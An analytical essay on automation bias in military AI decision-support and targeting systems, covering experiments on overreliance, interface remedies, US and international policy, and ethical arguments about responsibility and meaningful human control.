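Explanations of a system's outputs often make people more likely to accept wrong ones, even though explanations and confidence ratings should help operators judge which outputs to trust. Heatmaps showing which part of a mammogram had influenced the AI improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right but tended to lead to overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. Other experiments in Romeo and Conti's review found that complex explanations overloaded people and that very simple ones were especially misleading when the advice was wrong.

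An experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 people solved mazes with AI help, is an exception. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. This suggests that a good explanation makes errors easier to find. Targeting software that only describes a building as "consistent with a military compound" gives an analyst nothing to check, but if it shows that the last confirmation came from a 2013 photograph, she can ask for a newer one.

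Confidence displays have a similar limit. Ibrahim and colleagues report that indicators of certainty affect how much people overrely on AI, but that language models still can't reliably estimate their own certainty. Even an accurate confidence figure covers only what the system has assessed, so it might not reveal an outdated record like the one at Minab.

Experiments with military tasks are not much more encouraging. Tatasciore and Loft had 160 undergraduates manage missions for uninhabited vehicles with a recommender designed to be transparent. Feedback on how well they had calibrated their trust did not help them recognise wrong recommendations. A drone command simulation with 30 participants suggests that one reason may be that people overrely on a system to save mental effort, rather than because they trust it too much. If so, correcting their trust would not remove the cause of their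 overreliance.

### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing functions* are features that interrupt quick acceptance of a system's advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them on 199 people choosing ingredient substitutes for meals. The features made people ask for the AI's advice, wait for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. When the AI was wrong, these people followed it less often than those who saw its advice straight away with an explanation or a measure of uncertainty. When the AI was right, both kinds of design worked about equally well.

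Participants disliked the forcing functions, which took more effort, and trusted those systems less. Across the designs, participants performed worse with the ones they rated better. An armed force that chose displays by crew preference could therefore end up with the one that produced the most errors.

Asking for the human's judgement first can also replace one kind of mistake with another. In tests with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, showing the AI's advice first improved accuracy overall but made wrong advice more harmful. When doctors answered first, some clung to their own judgement, and others became complacent after the AI agreed with them.

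The cadets, the participants in the nine-country survey and the simulated drone operators all gave their own answer before receiving advice. An air-defence display usually shows its label at once, so those experiments may underestimate how strongly a wrong label influences a crew.

Designers can also make people look at the source data. In Kupfer's study, people checked less when the dashboard combined everything into a single score than when it showed separate scores for education, skills and personality. Those who saw the single score made no worse decisions, however, so more checking does not necessarily mean fewer errors. Under rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, the Pentagon's programmers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software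 Development*. A similar rule for targeting could block approval until an analyst had opened a recent image of the site. Palantir's new checks on the intelligence behind a target would not replace such a rule, because an analyst can ignore an automated check.

Making rejection as easy as approval is a simple change that would remove one reason for tired analysts to approve everything, but there is less direct evidence that it works. A command could test it by requiring a short reason for both approvals and rejections on half its consoles, then comparing errors with the other half. It would have to plant some incorrect targets, because a higher rejection rate could just as well mean that analysts were rejecting correct ones.

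### Staffing, review and tempo

Commanders can also reduce errors by giving people more time. Cao and colleagues found that an AI's suggestion influenced their 40 participants more when they had less time to decide after seeing it. Participants trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to look at the problem beforehand. The effect was weaker for spatial reasoning than for estimating a count, so the same time limit may be harmless in one job and dangerous in another.

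Adding analysts can preserve the time for each review without preventing a rise in wrong strikes. In the earlier example, if the command raises the daily number of targets from 40 to 200, the targeting cell would need sixteen more analysts to keep an hour for each review. Even if they caught the same share of errors as before, they would approve five times as many wrong targets a day. Only a cap on daily targets, or more accurate nominations, would keep the daily number of wrong strikes down.

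The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists were supposed to help supply the independent evidence that independent review needs. According to Military Times, the inspector general's review in May 2026 found that their programme had lost staff and funding for its data platform, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run a centre for protecting civilians.

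Incident reporting could give analysts feedback they rarely get. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. Steven Feldstein wanted reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had correctly identified their targets. These reports would be most useful if they also covered wrong recommendations that people caught, because a list of only the failures that caused harm can't show how often checking works. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents and found that the number of overreliance cases had grown as AI spread. The database doesn't record how often AI was used, so the risk per use could have risen or fallen.

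Some of this work could start in individual units. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, offers five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting. An army could introduce them in half its units first and compare how many planted errors each half catches.

### Recommendations at three levels

Kahn and colleagues (2024) organise their advice by who can act on it:

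| Level | Recommendation | Main case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Set standards for how well users must understand a system, and requalify them when it changes | Drivers who misunderstood Tesla's Autopilot |
| Technical design | Keep to a consistent design philosophy, and explain any departure to existing users | Airbus and Boeing cockpits |
| Organisation | Review policies regularly so that they fit the technology and the organisation's priorities | Patriot and Aegis |

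The cases give stronger evidence that the problems exist than that the proposed solutions work. Boeing added software to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Better communication would plausibly have helped, but a case study can't show how much. The cockpit cases also give a reason not to rely on training alone, because confusing alarms can mislead even highly trained pilots.

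Tesla's attempt to correct its drivers' overreliance on automation shows why remedies need testing. In December 2023 it recalled two million cars and updated their software to make alerts more prominent and suspend drivers who repeatedly stopped paying attention. The recall required no training, and drivers could easily ignore the written instructions. By April 2024 the US road-safety regulator had opened an investigation into whether the fix worked.

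### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive sets requirements without banning any particular weapon.

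Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording of 2012. Kahn considers the wording a deliberate choice that covers a wide range of systems and keeps people responsible for all of them. A flexible standard makes sense if a missile-defence crew has seconds to decide and a strike planner has days, but violations of it are hard to prove.

How the directive applies depends on the system:

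| System | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A new weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself | Covered. Senior officials must approve it before development and again before use |
| A supervised defence of a base or ship against incoming missiles, such as Patriot or Aegis in automatic mode | Covered, but usually exempt from the senior review |
| A homing missile fired at a target an operator has chosen | Covered as semi-autonomous, also without the senior review |
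| Software for intelligence or planning that is not a weapon system | Not covered |

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The last row matters most for civilian harm from planned strikes. Maven probably belongs in that row when staff use it to assemble target lists, although the directive covers targeting functions built into a weapon.

Several of the directive's requirements would address failures in past accidents. The display must show clearly what the operator has to do, what the system will do, and the system's status. Such a display might have prevented the second Patriot accident. The services must also certify that operators are trained, and regularly review whether the training covers a system's limitations. But the directive never mentions automation bias and does not require anyone to measure how often operators accept wrong outputs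 or reject right ones.

The 2023 version still seems to be in force. A July 2026 article in Just Security argued that its definitions needed an update, and Military Times treated it as current policy that September.

### International texts and civil security

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it addresses the bias through training, although the experiments support changing the design of the systems at least as much.

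Kahn reports that the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons also refers to automation bias in its draft text. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and its draft is not binding. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that states agreed in September 2026 on basic elements for defining such weapons and left the next steps to a review conference on 16–20 November. A treaty limited to these weapons would not cover decision-support systems like Maven, and the American directive probably doesn't either.

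Among civil security agencies, the US Department of Homeland Security bars its staff from arresting or searching people based solely on AI output. In 2026 it allowed its chief AI officer to waive any requirement of the policy, including its bans, if the exception is lawful and fits government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Police officers have broken similar rules on face recognition, which suggests that someone must check the case file before an arrest for such a ban to work.

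### The push for speed

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced it would become an "AI-first" force. Its strategy calls for redesigning military work around current AI, and in June President Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Most remedies that reduce errors in experiments take time or effort, so forcing functions and second reviews are the obvious things to cut if units are judged by how quickly they act.

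There are signs that oversight is falling behind, although the policy doesn't make this inevitable, since AI can also save time that staff could spend on checking. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. This may be partly because some projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

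Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She proposed testing systems under realistic time pressure, which would at least show how much accuracy a command loses when it speeds up.

### Reducing overtrust without causing undertrust

The firing ban after the second Patriot accident reduced one risk by increasing another, and training can do the same to a lesser degree. In the earlier example, a crew's imperfect identification aid flags 49 harmless tracks and 19 hostile ones. Suppose the crew takes a course that covers only the aid's failures. Before the course, the crew rejects 80 per cent of the false flags and 10 per cent of the true ones. Afterwards, it rejects 90 per cent of the false flags and 40 per cent of the true ones.

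| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tracks fired on | about 10 | about 5 |
| True flags rejected | about 2 | about 8 |
| Hostile tracks missed, including one the aid never flagged | about 3 | about 9 |

A study that counted only wrongful engagements would find that the course halved them, but not that missed threats tripled. On these figures, the course does more good than harm only if a wrongful engagement is at least about 1.2 times as bad as a missed threat.

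A trial that measured both could work like this:

1. Researchers randomly assign whole crews to the usual training, to a course on the aid's failures, or to a course of the same length that also includes cases in which the aid was right and most crews were wrong.
2. Every crew then works several long simulated watches. The researchers know what each track really is.
3. They count the false flags each crew accepts, the true flags it rejects, and the hostile tracks it finds without a flag.
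4. Before each watch, crew members rate their trust in the aid's flags and in its silence separately.
5. On a random third of the tracks, they give their own judgement before seeing the aid's. Asking every time would turn the trial into a test of a forcing function.
6. The researchers repeat the test six months later to see whether the effect lasts.

The researchers would need about 200 false flags in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 per cent in the share of false flags that crews accept. In practice they would need more, because decisions by the same crew tend to be similar. Errors of omission would be harder to study because the aid misses only one hostile track per thousand, so 200 misses would take 200,000 tracks. The researchers could plant extra misses, but crews that met them often would become more watchful than they would be at sea.

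Before the trial, the service should also decide how many missed threats it would accept to prevent one wrongful engagement. Otherwise, supporters of the course could cite the first row of the table as evidence that it works, and opponents could cite the last row as evidence that it doesn't.

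## Ethical concerns about trusting these systems

When a military or security service decides how many missed threats it will accept to prevent one wrongful engagement, it makes a moral choice for people who have no say in it. Some of those people will die because an operator trusted a system when it was wrong or ignored it when it was right. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whom to blame for such deaths and whether armed forces should rely on these systems to choose targets at all.

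### Failing to check and deferring anyway

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways of wrongly following a machine. In *weak automation bias*, the operator doesn't check easily available evidence that contradicts the system. In *strong automation bias*, she has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway. Suppose the software lists a target as a barracks, but a recent photograph available on an analyst's screen shows a playground. She shows the weak form if she approves the strike without opening the photograph, and the strong form if she sees the playground but approves the strike because the software still lists a barracks.

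Jovchevski and colleagues treat weak bias as negligence. Someone whose job includes checking owes care to the people a mistake would hurt. If she could have checked but didn't, she exposed them to an avoidable risk, even though she meant no harm. The argument therefore depends on whether the evidence was accessible to her. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if a person trained for the role could recognise the contradiction, and not if her workload or a poor display made it unreasonably hard to find.

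That condition excuses many operators. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado sent it an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply, so by the RAF board's account the crew had little contrary evidence to ignore. Jovchevski and colleagues cite this accident as automation bias, but it seems to fail their own test. They do apply the test to Lavender, and say that if Israeli analysts had only seconds for each name, the resulting deaths came from "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system. Most of the blame then belongs to whoever set the pace. The analyst may still deserve some, because even with 20 seconds she could have reported that she wasn't really checking anything.

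Strong automation bias is harder to identify. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts used an AI to help them make 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample. In 67 cases they replaced their own assessment with the AI's, which made 29 estimates more accurate and 38 less accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38, about 7 per cent of all the estimates, as strong automation bias.

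The experts deferred to the system in all 67 cases, and they couldn't know which would turn out badly. If deferring was a fault in the 38 that did, it is hard to see why it wasn't one in the other 29. An expert who is unsure may also have good reason to prefer a system with a strong record.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply that calibration depends on how good the system is, however confident its user feels. They also imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system has little data on applicants with irregular incomes, but still lets it overrule his judgement of such an applicant. He had a specific reason for doubt, so his lack of confidence doesn't excuse him. The example is more convincing than the general claim, because a person who overtrusts a system after being misled about it has done nothing wrong. To blame him, we would have to show that he had reason to know better, as the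 police officer who arrested Jason Killinger did when he saw another name on the driving licence.

People sometimes follow a machine against their own judgement. In a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, some participants thought another player was very unlikely to cooperate. Without advice, 6 per cent of them cooperated with that player, compared with 44 per cent when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as AI-generated. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

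### Whether a good record justifies killing

Jovchevski and colleagues think strong bias is a moral failure even when the operator isn't careless. They start from the view that a decision to kill should rest on human moral judgement, because a machine can't appreciate the worth of the life it ends. The person deciding must therefore be able to justify the attack with facts about the particular target. An operator who defers to the system despite seeing contrary evidence can say only that it is usually right. They conclude that including a person achieves little if she defers like this, and that her error is more troubling than the same error by a machine that commanders had openly allowed to decide alone.

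One objection is that a system's record is itself evidence about the target. Suppose a system labels 99% of aircraft correctly, an officer judging by eye gets 90% right, hostile and harmless aircraft are equally common, and the two make their mistakes independently. If the system marks an aircraft as hostile and the officer thinks it is an airliner, the odds are 11 to 1 that the system is right. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a machine reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they can't verify.

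However, her disagreement has raised the chance that the aircraft is harmless from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. Near an airline route, where the system might be right only nine times in ten, the chance would be 50 per cent. "It is usually right" is therefore a real reason, but its strength depends on the conditions, and an officer who gives it should be able to say how often the system is right in similar conditions. She should also look for more evidence if she has time, because an 8 per cent chance of killing a planeload of passengers is much worse than a 1 per cent chance.

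Jovchevski and colleagues suggest building *defeaters* into the software, which are prompts that challenge its output. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the data, such as a building's record being ten years old. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, such as a photograph of children in the yard. They prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias, but concede that too many such prompts could overload operators or become so routine that nobody reads them.

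### Sparrow's argument that nobody is responsible

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has not malfunctioned. It had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, and a human who acted on them would face trial for a war crime. His argument runs as follows:

1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death. We owe this to our enemies as a minimum of respect, and their families are entitled to know who killed them and why.
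2. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong target, or if it learned from experience to do things they couldn't predict.
3. The commander isn't responsible either. An artillery officer accepts that some shells will go astray, but an autonomous weapon chooses its targets, and it would be unfair to punish her for choices she didn't control.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
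5. Since nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but understand too little to be blamed. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against him. They argue that Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is plainly responsible for killings by the children he armed. Giving a weapon to someone unfit to use it is negligent, they say, and the same would be true of giving one to a machine.

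Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for a weapon the way engineers divide it for a bridge. Regulators decide how reliable the weapon must be and in what conditions, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it only where the standard applies. If a civilian dies because one of them failed at their task, that person is to blame. This still leaves a gap in responsibility, because no weapon is perfect. If the regulators were right to permit a few failures and one of those failures kills a civilian, nobody is to blame.

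Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This makes punishment fairer, since the person volunteered for it. But the volunteer would have no more control over the weapon than before, and the promise would mean little to a victim's family if no court ever acted on it.

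These replies rebut Sparrow's claim that nobody could be responsible, because somebody always decides to deploy the weapon. They are weaker if that person couldn't have known how often the weapon failed. A commander who uses a weapon with a tested error rate has accepted a known risk. If nobody measured the rate, she can say she had no warning, the engineers can say she used the weapon in the wrong place, and an outsider can't tell who is right.

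Sparrow's problem also arises with decision support. He describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether we can hold the pilot responsible if the display is wrong. On Simpson and Müller's approach, the pilot would answer for how carefully he checked, and the people who certified the display would answer for its accuracy. Investigators could divide the blame this way only if they knew what the display had shown and how often it was wrong. The US military told Airwars and The Independent that it couldn't tell whether one fatal strike was among those that had used AI. In such cases the gap in responsibility comes from missing records, and an armed force can fix that without settling any philosophical question.

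### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that when an automated system fails, the wrong person will be held responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the system's operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame even though a light on their panel had misled them about a stuck valve.

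Some military accidents fit her account. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for the second Patriot shootdown, and the Navy dismissed the top officers of the John S. McCain, although other people had designed the equipment they misunderstood. Her account doesn't explain other cases as well. American investigators cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado, and the defence secretary dropped the censure of the air-defence adviser on the Vincennes.

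Elish's idea could also excuse people who deserve blame, since nearly every operator can point to a bad display or a tired team. An armed force could test the excuse by putting twenty similar crews through the same events in a simulator, with the same screens and the same amount of time. If fifteen made the same mistake, punishing the original crew would achieve little, and the designers and commanders would deserve more of the blame. If only one did, the original crew would have a weaker excuse. The simulator couldn't reproduce the fear of a real attack, so the test would probably make the original crew look somewhat worse than it was.

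Other writers fear that machines will protect people from blame they deserve. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will use AI as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgement. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a similar worry, that soldiers who can blame their technology will take less care. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom didn't consider software that predicts reoffending especially reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the risk to themselves.

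Elish and Filler describe opposite outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whom the organisation punishes. If an officer expects trouble for overriding a correct warning but none for following a wrong one, she will tend to follow warnings even when she doubts them. If she expects all the blame for any wrongful attack, she may hesitate when a missile really is coming. In both cases, the organisation's disciplinary record affects how much she relies on the system without changing how much she trusts it.

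### Whether soldiers can trust a weapon

Heather Roff and David Danks argue in "Trust but Verify" (2018) that soldiers currently have no good way to trust an autonomous weapon. People can trust a tool such as a rifle because it is predictable, but a truly autonomous weapon will adapt to the changing conditions of war, so soldiers won't be able to predict it well enough. They would need the sort of trust they have in a comrade, which comes from understanding that person's values, beliefs and dispositions. Armed forces don't buy weapons or train with them in ways that let soldiers develop that understanding.

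Roff and Danks may be asking for too much predictability. Simpson and Müller point out that nobody can predict which patients will hallucinate after taking the malaria drug mefloquine, but a regulator can still decide to accept hallucinations in one patient in a thousand and check whether the drug meets that limit. Similarly, a commander who knew how many mistakes to expect from a weapon could rely on it even if she couldn't predict each one.

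Roff and Danks could reply that a drug trial is informative because future patients will resemble those in the trial, whereas an enemy changes tactics to defeat the weapon. Joseph Chapa, the former officer who studies military ethics, gave another reason for caution in September 2026, when he testified that small changes in the inputs to statistical AI can produce very different outputs, according to Military Times. A failure rate measured on a test range may therefore not hold in the next war.

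It is less clear that trust in a weapon's values would help. Software that labels a school as a barracks has no values in the sense that a comrade does, but it applies thresholds and categories that people chose. Whether a targeting system deserves soldiers' trust therefore depends partly on whether they can trust those people and the officials who tested their work. Armed forces could give soldiers some grounds for that trust by telling them how the system performed in tests, who ran the tests and what error rate the designers accepted.

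### Meaningful control and an approval in seconds

Many states and campaigners say that people must keep *meaningful human control* over weapons. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, asks whether it is enough for a human to push the final button with a limited understanding of the system. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It has two conditions:

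- *Tracking*: the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Suppose an analyst has 20 seconds to approve a strike on a building that her software lists as a barracks but that has since become a clinic. The tracking condition requires that this change stop the attack. The analyst sees only the old listing, so she will approve the strike either way, and the condition fails unless someone or something else in the process would catch the change. The tracing condition may also fail, because the analyst doesn't know how the software chose the building, and her commander, who set the pace, wrongly believes that the software checks the age of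 its records.

Suppose a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles within six seconds, without human approval. Its captain has read the test results, keeps friendly aircraft out of the area, and switches the gun off whenever an airliner comes within range. Both conditions may hold here, even though no human approved the shot. The philosopher Nathan Wood similarly argues that setting limits on targets and operations in advance can preserve control and responsibility even when nobody supervises the weapon. On this view, human approval of each attack is neither necessary nor sufficient for control.

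The definition's tracing requirement is easy to satisfy on paper, because an armed force can nearly always name a senior officer who has read the manual. Tracking is also a matter of degree. A command could measure it by including clinics and schools among the targets in an exercise and counting how many the whole process rejects, but someone would still have to decide whether 90 per cent is good enough. The American directive on autonomous weapons leaves a similar decision open by requiring "appropriate" human judgement.

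*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing at which Chapa spoke on 16 September 2026, dealt with the same problem. Anna Mysyshyn, the Ukrainian researcher who said that an approval button doesn't demonstrate control, told members of the US House of Representatives that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to stop it.

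Her account suggests a minimum standard that is easier to apply than the philosophers' definition. An operator's approval adds no protection if the operator could not have learned that the target was civilian, or could not have stopped the attack after learning it. Küsters and Conradie (2026) similarly argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that existing oversight keeps a human in the process in name, while automation bias, opaque systems and pressure from above undermine it.

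### Civilians who never agreed to the risk

Unlike a pilot who relies on Auto-GCAS, an analyst who relies on targeting software mostly puts other people at risk. Those people haven't agreed to the risk, and most of them don't know about it. If it is wrong to impose a risk of death on people who haven't consented to it and gain nothing from it, then it is wrong to attack based on a fallible system's output.

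Taken literally, this argument would forbid nearly every attack, since civilians don't consent to human error either. Simpson and Müller therefore argue that autonomous weapons are permissible only if a civilian's risk of unjust death is lower than it would be with an all-human force, and as low as technology allows. If both conditions are met, the civilian gains from the change, even though the soldiers who no longer have to fight gain more.

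Simpson and Müller don't accept that fewer total deaths are enough to justify a policy. In an example they borrow from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it fivefold for the remaining million, and 11 die. Simpson and Müller find the second policy objectionable because nobody can justify it to the million people whose risk went up.

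Armed forces could easily violate Simpson and Müller's principle without noticing. In a hypothetical war, a million civilians each face a 10 in 100,000 risk of being killed because analysts mistake them for fighters, so 100 die. New software cuts the risk to 4 in 100,000 for the 900,000 who live in towns, but raises it to 30 in 100,000 for the 100,000 herders, who travel in groups and carry rifles against thieves. The total falls to 66, and the armed force could truthfully announce that its software had cut deaths by about a third. But the herders' risk has tripled, so on Simpson and Müller's view the force should not use the software on them. The force would notice this only if it counted errors separately for each group.

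Mysyshyn told the commission that AI wouldn't correct a system whose designers assumed that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment added that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within that limit. Better-calibrated trust wouldn't protect anybody in either case, or in the case of Lavender, whose error rate Israeli commanders reportedly accepted.

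Software that makes fewer errors per strike can still fail Simpson and Müller's test if commanders use it to strike many more targets. Some ethicists reject the test. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argue that a state may sometimes give its own soldiers' safety priority over that of enemy civilians, which would permit some weapons that Simpson and Müller would ban.

### What the law requires before an attack

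The law of war requires attackers to take precautions, though it doesn't require civilians' consent. Under Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm as far as feasible, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

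"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the law requires more of a planner choosing next week's targets than of a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile. The UN mission said the United States had failed to meet this duty at Minab.

The law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. If the software showed no warning, a commander could therefore claim that she honestly believed the target was military. That claim is weak if she could easily have learned that the software didn't check for outdated records. Verifying a target with a tool requires knowing what the tool leaves out, so a commander who never asked has arguably not done everything feasible to verify the target.

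Legal debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons, but Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) that software that only advises can also weaken the human judgement on which precautions depend, through automation bias and the speed and scale of the targeting it makes possible. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raises a related concern about armed forces using AI to help decide whom to target, how much force to use and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. Weighing that harm is a legal judgement about whether an attack would be excessive, and there is often no correct answer to test the software against.

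Faster software can strengthen the duty to check its results. If software finishes a day's work in minutes, planners have hours left to check the result and can less easily claim that checking wasn't feasible. A commander who uses those hours for more strikes has chosen not to take a precaution that the software made possible.

### The case for relying on the machine

People also make deadly mistakes without AI, as when the F-15 pilots misidentified the Black Hawks. If an aid would make such errors rarer under the same conditions, a commander who refuses it because she dislikes machines making decisions accepts avoidable deaths. The duty to take feasible precautions could even require her to use it.

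The House commission opened its hearing with a case that seems to favor human judgment over automation. In 2004, two men fired a machine gun from a car near an American patrol in Kirkuk, Iraq. The squad leader, Nick Ellison, saw panic on one man's face and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Software looking for weapons would have detected the gun, which might have led to the men being killed.

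But Ellison was face to face with the man, unlike an analyst watching drone video from another continent. The relevant comparison is between software and that analyst, given the same images and the same amount of time. We also can't infer from one soldier's good decision how often soldiers in his position make bad ones. Feldstein, who was otherwise critical of the Pentagon, told the commission that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, which are tasks that tired people do badly.

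Someone who believes that killing requires human judgement may object that greater accuracy doesn't address their concern, which is that a family should be able to learn who decided to kill their relative and why. This is a serious objection, but a villager who had to choose would probably prefer a smaller chance of being killed to a better explanation for their family afterwards. Armed forces can also do both by using the more accurate aid and recording who approved each attack and on what evidence.

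Supporters of these systems therefore need to show that the systems are more accurate in use. A manufacturer's test of the software alone is not enough, because accuracy also depends on the people using it. Airport screeners with an aid found fewer bare explosives than the aid would have found alone, and analysts who defer to an aid too readily could do worse than they would without one. A fair test would give trained teams the same files on past targets, which investigators have since confirmed as civilian or military, and let half the teams use the software. The teams would work at the pace commanders demand in war, and the test would count the civilian sites they approved and the military sites they rejected, separately for different places and groups of people.

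If unaided teams wrongly approved 4 per cent of the files and aided teams 2 per cent, such a test would need about 1,140 files in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A military that struck more than 1,000 targets in a day could manage that. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the commission that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than from governments. While that continues, armed forces that say AI makes their attacks safer for civilians are asking the public to trust the system on much weaker evidence than they should require from their own officers.
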